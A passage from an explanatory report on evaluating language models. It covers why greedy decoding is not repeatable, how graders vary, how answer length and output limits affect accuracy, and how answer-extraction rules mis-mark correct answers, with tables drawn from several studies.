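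Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, because outside companies hosted the models. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its answers were the same every time. This fits the batch-size explanation, but rounding may not explain everything they saw. Mixtral chose the same option in all ten runs for only 7% of the college mathematics questions, which looks more like ordinary sampling than rounding that occasionally tips a near-tie.

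Yuan and colleagues controlled the hardware. They tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Each model ran with greedy decoding in twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They ran all twelve set-ups in BF16, FP32 and FP16, another 16-bit format, which rounds more finely than BF16. The table gives standard deviations across the twelve set-ups, with accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the standard deviation in answer length, averaged over the questions.

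| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | AIME'24: FP16 | AIME'24: FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | MATH500: FP32 | Tokens per answer, AIME'24: BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 |

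Yuan and colleagues summarise the top row as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the full ranges are wider. Twelve scores on a 30-question test can have a standard deviation of 9.15 points only if the highest and lowest are at least six questions, or 20 points, apart. Two teams could run this model correctly at temperature zero and publish scores that far apart. The deviation is also larger than the roughly 5 points typical when such models answer AIME'24 once with random sampling, so greedy decoding in BF16 did not make scores more stable here.

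The same model's accuracy varied much less on MATH500, although more than 90% of its answers there diverged at some point in BF16. With 500 questions, gains and losses are more likely to cancel out, and many of the answers that diverged must still have reached the same result. In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers diverged, usually late in the text.

### Are some models noisier than others?

The reasoning models in the table vary far more than the ordinary ones, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that their calculations are no less exact. The study measured token probabilities instead of finished answers. It put ten multiple-choice questions to four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model. Each question ran 50 times, alongside other requests that varied, on four kinds of processor. The comparison stopped at the first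 token where the runs diverged, so that all the probabilities compared followed the same text.

About 90% of the token probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% moved by as much as 5%. Most of the tokens in that 90% had almost no chance of appearing anyway, which makes the figure less reassuring. Probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

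The softmax formula explains this pattern. Rounding errors in the token scores were about equally large everywhere, but an error of a given size changes a probability more when the candidate tokens have similar scores. With two candidates, raising one token's score by 0.125 lifts its probability from 50% to 53.1%, but only from 99% to 99.1%.

The shifts were similar in all four models, on all four processors and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore doubt that some models are inherently noisier. Models with unstable benchmark scores probably have more near-ties between tokens or write longer answers. This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that the top two tokens are often close together in reasoning models. The explanation is still an inference, because Fu and colleagues did not measure benchmark accuracy and tested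 only ten questions on single GPUs. If they are right, an evaluator could estimate how fragile a greedy score is from one run, by looking for near-ties in its token probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found more in large ones. The two studies may have measured different effects, because Yuan's team compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, while Fu's team used a single GPU and changed the other requests in the batch. Neither result supports a general rule for choosing a batch size.

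### Graders change their verdicts too

When a language model grades the answers, its verdicts can also change between runs. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source program for safety evaluations from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Borderline answers then got different verdicts in identical runs, with up to about 50% disagreement over 20 runs on a single item.

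Setting the grader's temperature to zero made its verdicts more consistent but not fully repeatable. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items, even when Tamba also restricted the grader to its single most likely token. Because all seven items were borderline, the result doesn't show what share of verdicts would change in a whole evaluation. If the grader passed or failed 10 items in a 200-item test at random with equal probability, this would give the score a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Changed verdicts matter more when a single one can decide whether a developer releases a model. Tamba recommends that evaluators report grader disagreement next to the scores.

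*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety judges changed which of two answers they preferred between runs at temperature zero, but it offers a less worrying interpretation of this behaviour. A small numerical error can change the vote only if the judge rates the two answers almost equally, so the flip may fairly reflect a tie. On this reading, the mistake is to record one vote as a firm preference, and the remedy is to repeat the judgement and average the results.

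In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The five scores for one answer had an average standard deviation of 0.07 at T = 0, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. But when the five scores were averaged, their correlation with the intended order of the answers was about 0.88 at all three temperatures. This order was easy to preserve because the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. Ranking close competitors would need more repeats.

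A low temperature also doesn't make a judge consistent in other ways. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) scored how unstable Qwen3-4B was when judging pairs of difficult answers, and the score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

In a safety test, both the tested model and the grader can be inconsistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether models refuse harmful requests, using 876 prompts and one judge model. For Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0 reduced the flip rate from 23.6% to 5.1%, which still left about one decision in twenty unstable.

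### Remedies and what they cost

People who run a model on their own hardware can make greedy decoding repeatable in two main ways. The first is to calculate in FP32, which makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change which of two tokens scores higher. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They also built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits only for the calculation.

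The second way is to fix the order of the additions without changing the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the batch size no longer affects them. For example, the new code always adds 1,000 numbers in three groups of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary code might use four groups of 250 or some other division, depending on how busy the processor is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same idea into SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models.

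| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout | 2.2% of MATH500 answers still diverged | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| LayerCast | Fewer than 3.4% diverged | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
| Thinking Machines Lab's code | All 1,000 answers about Feynman identical | 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test job on a smaller model |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | One output per prompt in 50 trials, where normal mode gave up to 18 | 34% more time on average |

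The last two rows come from different workloads, so they don't show that one method is faster than the other. When SGLang's mode came out in September 2025, it did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it guaranteed a fixed order only on one or two GPUs. Neither method is guaranteed to produce the same text on another type of GPU or with another software version. FP32 did well across Yuan and colleagues' twelve set-ups, which included two GPU types.

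SGLang can also repeat sampled answers. It derives the random numbers for each request from a seed, so the same prompt, settings and seed produce the same text at any temperature.

### What hosted services guarantee

Most evaluators of commercial models can't apply any of these remedies, because the provider controls the hardware and the batches. Anthropic's *Glossary* states that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic", whether users reach Claude directly or through another company's cloud. Newer Claude models no longer accept temperature zero. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 confirms the forum report that Opus 4.7 rejects non-default temperature values with an error, and later models do the same. OpenRouter can still ignore such values by removing them before it passes the request on.

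In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting together with a "fingerprint", a code that identifies the model version and server configuration. Outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the fingerprint and all other settings matched. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can vary even then. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI is phasing the seed out of its older interface and does not offer it in the newer one. Another forum post, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1. OpenAI's current reference says only that available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, so an evaluator has to check each one.

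Cohere, a Canadian developer, makes a stronger promise in *Temperature*, saying that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". But on its page about seeds, Cohere warns that updates to a model may change the output for a given seed, so the promise is most reliable for runs made close together in time.

### An identical output and a well-estimated score

A perfectly repeatable score can still be a poor estimate of what the model can do. A deterministic server would return Qwen2-7B's lucky answer to the karate-class problem every time, giving the model full marks for a question it usually gets wrong. The more repeatable model is also not necessarily the more accurate one. On college mathematics, GPT-3.5 chose the same option in all ten of Atil and colleagues' runs for 89% of the questions, but its median accuracy was 38%. GPT-4o was that consistent on only 50% of the questions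 and had a median accuracy of 69%.

A score can be stable even when hardly any two outputs match. Yuan and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 with sampling at T = 0.7, in six set-ups. In BF16, the standard deviation across set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 attempts at each question and 0.37 points when they averaged 64, compared with 9.15 points across the twelve set-ups for a single greedy run. FP32 no longer helped with 64 attempts, where its standard deviation was 0.74 points. Both 64-attempt figures are roughly what random sampling alone would produce.

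That stability requires 64 times as many answers. The extra answers are worth generating when the aim is to compare models, and Miller separately argues on statistical grounds against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A deterministic mode is more useful for finding a bug or checking exactly how a model arrived at a published answer. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs when there is enough compute, and using FP32 when an evaluation has to rely on a single greedy run.

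## Are longer answers more accurate?

Whether a longer answer is more accurate depends on why it is longer. Extra reasoning can lead a model to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed. But models tend to reason longer on difficult questions and also get more of them wrong, so long answers can be less accurate on average even when the reasoning helps. A final answer that makes more statements can also contain more errors.

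### How reasoning can help while long answers do worse

Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a model usually reasons longer on the hard ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability with short reasoning | 90% | 20% |
| Success probability with long reasoning | 95% | 40% |
| Questions the model answers with short reasoning | 90 | 10 |
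| Questions the model answers with long reasoning | 10 | 90 |

On average, 81 + 2 = 83 of the 100 short answers are correct, compared with 9.5 + 36 = 45.5 of the 100 long answers. Long answers are wrong about three times as often, even though long reasoning raises the chance of success on every question. An evaluator who looked only at the two averages might restrict the model to short answers, which would lower the model's score from 64% to 55%.

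Hochlehnert and colleagues sorted the outputs of reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks by length and found that longer outputs were wrong more often, especially above 10,000 tokens. Outputs close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Many of those hit the limit before finishing, but the pattern also held for answers that finished well before it. The pattern was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

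These counts pool easy and hard questions, so they don't show that length caused the errors. Length is still a useful warning sign: if a model answers one question many times and the evaluator takes the most common answer, an unusually long attempt probably deserves less trust.

### Changing the amount of reasoning on the same questions

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used two methods to vary how much nine models reasoned about the same questions. In one set of tests, they asked for more or less reasoning through a token budget in the prompt or the model's effort setting. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Each rank covers the same questions, so difficulty can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

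The tasks were designed to make long reasoning fail. One prompt states that you have an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little reasoning, but only 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The models would consider the simple answer, then go back to the irrelevant numbers and try to use them.

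With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%, but asking it to reason for longer did not cause a similar fall in accuracy. The distractions may therefore have misled the model on some attempts, making those answers both longer and less accurate.

The two methods disagreed even more clearly on Zebra puzzles, in which each clue rules out some of the possible arrangements. For o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy, but among five answers to the same puzzle, the longer ones were less accurate. An early mistake can lead to repeated contradictions, making an attempt both longer and more likely to fail. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but not the effect of these early mistakes.

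More reasoning can also help one model and hurt another. When the distraction was Python code, more reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from nearly perfect to about 80%, while o3's accuracy rose with its effort setting. The gap between them on this task therefore depended on how much each reasoned. Such cases are probably unusual, since accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K.

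On easy questions, extra reasoning often makes no difference. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks such as adding, sorting and finding a median. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, though it wrote about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. GPT-5 also reached its best score at low effort. A score of 97% leaves little room for improvement, so these results don't show whether high effort would help on harder problems.

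Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with reasoning switched off, 93% with the best reasoning budget and 92% with the largest. In the same study's main results, it scored 55%, and only 63% of those answers followed the requested format. The two tests must have differed in something besides the reasoning budget, and that difference affected the score far more than the budget did.

The study also compares Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with 6,066. On one division problem that both solved, Phi-4 wrote 47 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning wrote 1,456, checking its result three times. This comparison is weaker evidence about length, because the extra training changed more than the number of tokens. Prompts that asked Phi-4-reasoning to be concise cut its output by 63% but also lowered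 its accuracy, so at least some of the extra text helped.

### Can a request for brevity reverse a ranking?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes the most striking claim in favour of short answers. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and picked out the 115 on which small models beat large ones by more than five points. Three small and four large models then answered those problems again under different instructions.

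| Instruction | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Be brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |

When asked to be brief, the large models cut their median answer from 197 tokens to 78 and overtook the small models on two of the five benchmarks. Small models had led by 13.1 points on the GSM8K problems and 27.3 points on a set of science questions, but large models now led by 7.7 and 15.9 points. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the large models scored 61.7%, which suggests that a little reasoning was better than none.

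Length may not explain most of this. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed them under one prompt. Almost any new prompt would let those models solve some of them, so the test needed as a control a reworded prompt that did not mention length. The reversals also rest on very few problems, at most 13 from GSM8K and 11 from the science set.

The new instructions changed the format of the answers too. On multiple-choice questions, the original prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. The grading program marked any answer without a letter wrong. A large model that explained the right option in prose could therefore be marked wrong under the original prompt and right under the brief one, with no change in its reasoning.

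Even taken at face value, the 26.3-point gain on these 115 problems would raise the large models' overall score by only about 2 points if nothing else changed, because the problems make up 7.7% of the benchmark. That is enough to change the order of models with similar scores, but not to close a large gap.

### What an output limit does to a ranking

A model asked to be brief can plan a shorter solution, while an output limit just cuts it off. Researchers sometimes use a limit anyway because models don't follow length requests closely. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the amount of reasoning they requested and the amount they got. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find rules that turn one set of strings into another. Its researchers wanted to vary gpt-oss-120b's reasoning budget, but the model did not reliably keep to it, so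 they varied the maximum length of the whole sequence instead.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a range of output limits on three reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Lower limits reduced accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks, by amounts that depended on the model and the benchmark. Developers also use different limits for the scores they publish. On AIME'24, most developers in Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey allowed 32,768 tokens, but those of Oat-Zero allowed 3,000 and those of LIMR 3,072. Some of this difference is unavoidable because models built on Qwen2.5-Math handle much shorter texts, and the researchers gave those models only 4,096 tokens in their own tests. They recommend a limit high enough for the model to finish.

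Giving every model the same token limit penalises the models that write the most. When Srivastava and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning fell from 72.2% to 53.5% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 69.5% to 44.3%. Models without a reasoning stage stayed fairly stable. One of these, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 63.7% without the limit and used only 260 tokens on average. If the limit left Qwen2.5-14B's score unchanged, Phi-4-reasoning went from leading it by 8.5 points to trailing it by about 10.

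The same token limit also lets some models write more words than others, because model families split text into tokens differently. At the average words-per-token rates in Srivastava and colleagues' results, 1,024 tokens is about 626 words for Phi-4-reasoning and 551 for Qwen3-14B.

The evaluator must then decide how to score the answers that the limit cut off. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 questions. A always finishes and gets 70 right. B finishes 80 answers, gets 64 of them right, and hits the limit on the other 20.

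| Treatment of B's 20 unfinished answers | B's score | Leader (A has 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 64/100 = 64% | A |
| Retry once with the same limit; 10 finish and 4 are right | 68/100 = 68% | A |
| Retry with a higher limit; all 20 finish and 8 are right | 72/100 = 72% | B |
| Exclude them | 64/80 = 80% | B |

Excluding unfinished answers inflates B's score the most, because the questions a model runs out of room on are usually hard. A fairer comparison would drop the same 20 questions for both models. If A got 60 of the remaining 80 right, it would score 75%, and B's lead would shrink from 10 points to 5. The ranking would still cover only questions that B finished.

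Retrying has a different problem, since it gives B a second attempt at some questions when A gets only one. It also works poorly with greedy decoding because the second attempt is often much like the first. Naik and colleagues drew several candidate solutions to each problem and accepted any that fitted the examples. This is reasonable when a program can check a solution without knowing the answer, but the score measures success over several attempts and isn't comparable with pass@1.

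Counting unfinished answers as wrong is appropriate if users will face the same limit, because they won't get those answers either. Retrying every question with a higher limit gives a better measure of what a model can do. In either case, readers need to know how many answers hit the limit. In the example, B's 64% could mean 36 wrong conclusions, or 16 wrong conclusions and 20 missing ones.

### Longer final answers contain more errors

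So far, accuracy has meant reaching one correct result. An essay or a biography contains dozens of claims, and a common measure of its accuracy is factual precision, the share of those claims that are true.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A program split each text into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. For the biographies, precision (the share of facts that were supported) fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

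A small fall in precision can mean many more errors. If every 100 words contain 15 facts, a 100-word biography has about 14.2 true facts and 0.8 false ones, while a 500-word biography has 67.9 and 7.1. The longer biography has almost five times as many true facts and almost nine times as many false ones. Which one scores higher depends on whether the benchmark measures the number of true facts or the share of facts that are true.

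Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Early mistakes lead to later ones.** They put errors into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, against 90.8% after the original sentence.
- **A longer preceding text makes the model less reliable.** They asked for a 200-word section about a person's career after an earlier section of varying length. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5% whether roughly 100 or 400 words came before it.
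- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400-word texts on a single topic with 400-word texts split evenly between two topics. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per text and 88.3% with two. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains.

The explanation that models run out of reliable facts fits these results best. However, the checking program may have distorted the results, because it agreed with human annotators on only 89% of facts. Errors equally common at every length would largely cancel out in the comparison. But longer texts probably include more obscure facts, and if the program rejected true ones because it found no source for them, it would exaggerate the decline in accuracy.

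*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on questions about 600 Wikipedia topics. Each model answered five questions per topic separately, and also answered a single request that combined all five. OpenAI's o3-mini-high generated the questions and combined requests, and the researchers checked them by hand and corrected the few that were unsuitable. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered the questions separately. Since both forms asked for the same facts, missing knowledge cannot fully explain the models' failures in the longer answers.

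Within the combined answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of the drop may be because the later questions are harder, since a model that generates five questions from an article may well start with the best-known fact. Comparing accuracy on the first and fifth questions when the models answered them separately would show how much of the drop this explains.

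The study also found that accuracy rose to 57% after four correct answers in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors and successes reinforcing themselves. A simpler explanation is that half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed ones, so a run of correct answers often means that the model knows the topic. Zhao and colleagues' planted errors are a better test of whether one mistake causes the next, and they had almost no effect beyond the sentence that contained them. However, that test used only GPT-4o, and planted errors may affect smaller models more.

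These length effects can change model rankings when answer length is left to each model. A model with exactly GPT-4o's knowledge would score 4 points lower than GPT-4o in precision on biographies if it wrote 500 words and GPT-4o wrote 100.

### How much do models write when a few words would do?

Models differ greatly in how much they write. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer: a brief request to clarify an unclear message, a single fact, or one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered sufficient. The answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters, so a 100-character reply has an excess of 87 characters. The overall score is the average of the median excess in each of the three categories.

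The table shows six of the ten most concise entries among the 76 tested, in excess characters:

| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7 | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 89.8 | 196.5 | 45.5 | 27.5 |

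A model's verbosity depends heavily on the task. Grok 4 Fast added almost no extra text when asked for a line of code but 153.5 extra characters when asked for a simple fact, while GPT-4.1 mini did roughly the opposite. YapBench counts only final answers, and turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning barely changed their length. A model can therefore reason at length and still answer briefly, so an evaluator should record the length of the reasoning and the answer separately.

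There is little evidence that newer models are generally more verbose, although the oldest model in the table is the most concise. Across 57 models with known dates, the correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation and could easily be due to chance.

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that its prompts are easy enough for almost any current model. Its scores therefore can't show whether wordier models are less accurate. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added Jupiter's diameter and other details. Those details were correct, but a benchmark that checked only for "Jupiter" would have given full marks even if they had been wrong.

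### Temperature changes length as well

A test that changes only the temperature may also change how much a model writes. Song and colleagues measured average answer length in their comparison of greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1. The table shows how much longer or shorter the sampled answers were than the greedy ones on their two sets of open-ended requests:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
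|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | +3.2% | +1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | +4.3% | −3.2% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | +0.4% | −5.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | +0.4% | +3.0% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | −2.4% | +3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | +15.2% | +3.2% |

Greedy answers were usually slightly shorter than sampled ones, but three models were exceptions on one of the two benchmarks. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's sampled answers were 45% longer than its greedy ones, while GPT-4-Turbo's were less than 1% longer. Reasoning models can give longer answers with greedy decoding, as a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B did because many of its greedy answers got stuck in loops.

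Temperature can therefore affect a score indirectly, through length. If changing the temperature makes one model write longer answers, more of them may reach the output limit, and a judge that favours long answers may rate the model more highly. A temperature test that reports only accuracy can't separate these effects from a change in how well the model reasons, so it should also report the average length and the share of unfinished answers at each setting.

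## How does a long answer get the wrong mark when there is a right answer?

A long answer can contain the correct result and still get no credit. The extraction rule may fail to find the final answer, or may find it but fail to match it to the answer key. Reference graders avoid most of these errors because they compare meanings, but they can still misjudge an answer that adds information, rounds a number or names several possibilities.

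### One correct answer under different rules

The correct answer to the pencil question is 39. A model might reply, "Maya has 39 pencils left after giving 9 of her 48 away." Exact match compares the whole reply with the answer key, so it marks this reply wrong and would accept only "39".

Word-overlap scoring is more lenient. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. It then combines two shares: the part of the answer's words that belong to the sequence (precision) and the part of the reference's words that do (recall). Here the sequence is just "39", so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1. Their harmonic mean is:

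2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 = 15.4%

With a pass mark of 50%, the reply fails again. If an answer of n words contains all m words of the reference in the right order, its score is 2m/(m + n), which drops below 50% once the answer is more than three times as long as the reference. If the reference is one word, such an answer passes only if it has three words or fewer. The same measure can pass a wrong answer of similar length to the reference. If the reference is "24 June 1896", the answer "24 June 1986" shares two of its three words and scores 66.7%.

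Many evaluators ask the model to end with "Final answer:" and mark only what follows. The table shows four correct endings, all with "39" as the reference:

| End of the output | Text the rule finds | Exact match | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 39." | None | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Final answer: 39" | "39" | Right | 100% |
| "Final answer: 39 pencils" | "39 pencils" | Wrong | 66.7% |
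| "Final answer: Maya has 39 pencils left after giving 9 of her 48 away." | All twelve words | Wrong | 15.4% |

In the first row, the rule fails to find the answer. In the last two, it finds the answer, but the answer fails one or both comparisons. A long explanation before the final line does no harm if the final line is short.

Accepting any text that contains the reference answer can mark wrong answers correct, especially long ones, because they contain more numbers and names that could match by accident. This rule would correctly accept the twelve-word reply, but it would also accept the same reply if the correct answer were 9 or 48.

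### How many points the rules cost

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 36 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 15 benchmarks covering multiple choice, questions about a given passage, and mathematics. They used greedy decoding with an output limit of 2,048 tokens, and the prompt asked them to end with "Final answer:". After extracting an answer, the program scored it by exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for passage questions, and, for mathematics, Math-Verify, which checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal.

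To estimate what the scores should have been, the researchers had a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compare each answer with the reference. Eleven people labelled 3,212 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. In 22% of the 80 disagreements, intermediate results or partial answers in a long answer led the model to mislabel it. A difference of a point or two between the rule's scores and the model's could therefore be labelling error, but many differences were far larger.

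The table shows how the rule changed some models' scores, in percentage points, and their average rank among the 36 models:

| Model | Task type | Answer not found | Answer found but not matched | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | Passage | 0.0 | −28.7 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |
| Llama-3 70B | Passage | −0.1 | −18.3 | −18.4 | Up 6.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | Down 17.6 |
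| Qwen-3 4B | Multiple choice | −0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 | Up 3.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Up 4.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | Down 13.3 |

The effect of a marking error on rankings depends more on how unevenly it affects models than on how many points it removes. On passage questions, Gemma-3 27B almost always wrote the requested final line but often put too many words in it. It lost 28.7 points but fell only about two places, because most other models also lost a lot. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points and rose in the ranking. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B lost fewer points than Gemma had on passages but fell about 18 places, because many of its rivals lost almost nothing.

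The size of the error varied even between models from the same family. On multiple-choice questions, the rule shifted the gap between Qwen-3 32B and the much smaller Qwen-3 4B by 20.6 points in the smaller model's favour. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen-3 32B lost 38.6 points and fell 26 places. The rule nearly always found some text after "Final answer:", so the likely cause is extra material around the letter, such as the option's wording or symbols for bold type.

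A larger model is not always easier to mark. On the MATH benchmark, the rule for extracting answers found no final answer in 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's outputs, and the model's score fell by 73.1 points. For Llama-3 8B, the rule failed on 18.5% of outputs and the score fell by 19.8 points.

The share of answers that a rule fails to find doesn't reliably predict how many points a model loses. On the 30 questions of AIME'24, the rule found no final answer in 28 outputs from Gemma-3 1B and 28 from Ministral-3 14B. Gemma lost only two correct answers, because nearly all its outputs were wrong anyway, while Ministral lost 15. Some of these outputs probably hit the token limit before the final line, rather than failing to follow the format.

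The rule sometimes gave models too many points. Apertus 8B scored 5.8 points higher on GPQA under the rule than under the labels. The model may have named the right letter after reasoning that pointed to a different option. People agreed with the labels on 97.3% of the GPQA answers they checked, so labelling errors could also explain part of the difference.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small grader, with 210 million parameters, on about a million labelled answers. The next table shows how often each method agreed with the labels:

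| Method | Multiple choice | Passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Rule, with the small grader when the rule finds no answer | 90.5% | 75.2% | 89.9% |
| Small grader for every answer | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |

Using the grader only as a backup for missing answers helped little, which confirms that matching was the bigger problem. The small grader's agreement is somewhat inflated, though, because the same model labelled both its training data and the test answers, and the grader may have learned that model's mistakes.

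### When better marking changes the order

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a model for European languages, provides a more direct check because it compares an extraction rule with human marks. The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, gave them to three models and asked for answers in the form "the answer is X". A person then compared each answer with the correct one. Each cell shows the score under the rule, followed by the score from the human marks:

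| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 → 89 | 79 → 85 | 80 → 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 → 66 | 59 → 73 | 59 → 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 → 92 | 59 → 90 | 82 → 93 |
| GPQA | 42 → 50 | 54 → 62 | 46 → 46 |

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen under the rule but five points lower under human marking. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes the reversal largely to Gemma's stricter formatting. In the same table, Llama overtook Gemma on MMLU-Pro and GPQA under human marking. Qwen also went from a tie with Gemma to a 14-point lead on MMLU-Pro, and Gemma's lead over Qwen on GSM8K shrank from 23 points to 3.

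Qwen's five-point lead over Gemma on MMLU could be chance, since it comes from only a hundred questions. The marking error doesn't depend on sampling in the same way, because the rule and the person marked the same answers and the rule rejected correct ones. On the full benchmark, marked by three judge models, Qwen scored 84.0% and Gemma 80.4%, which supports the ranking from the person's marks.

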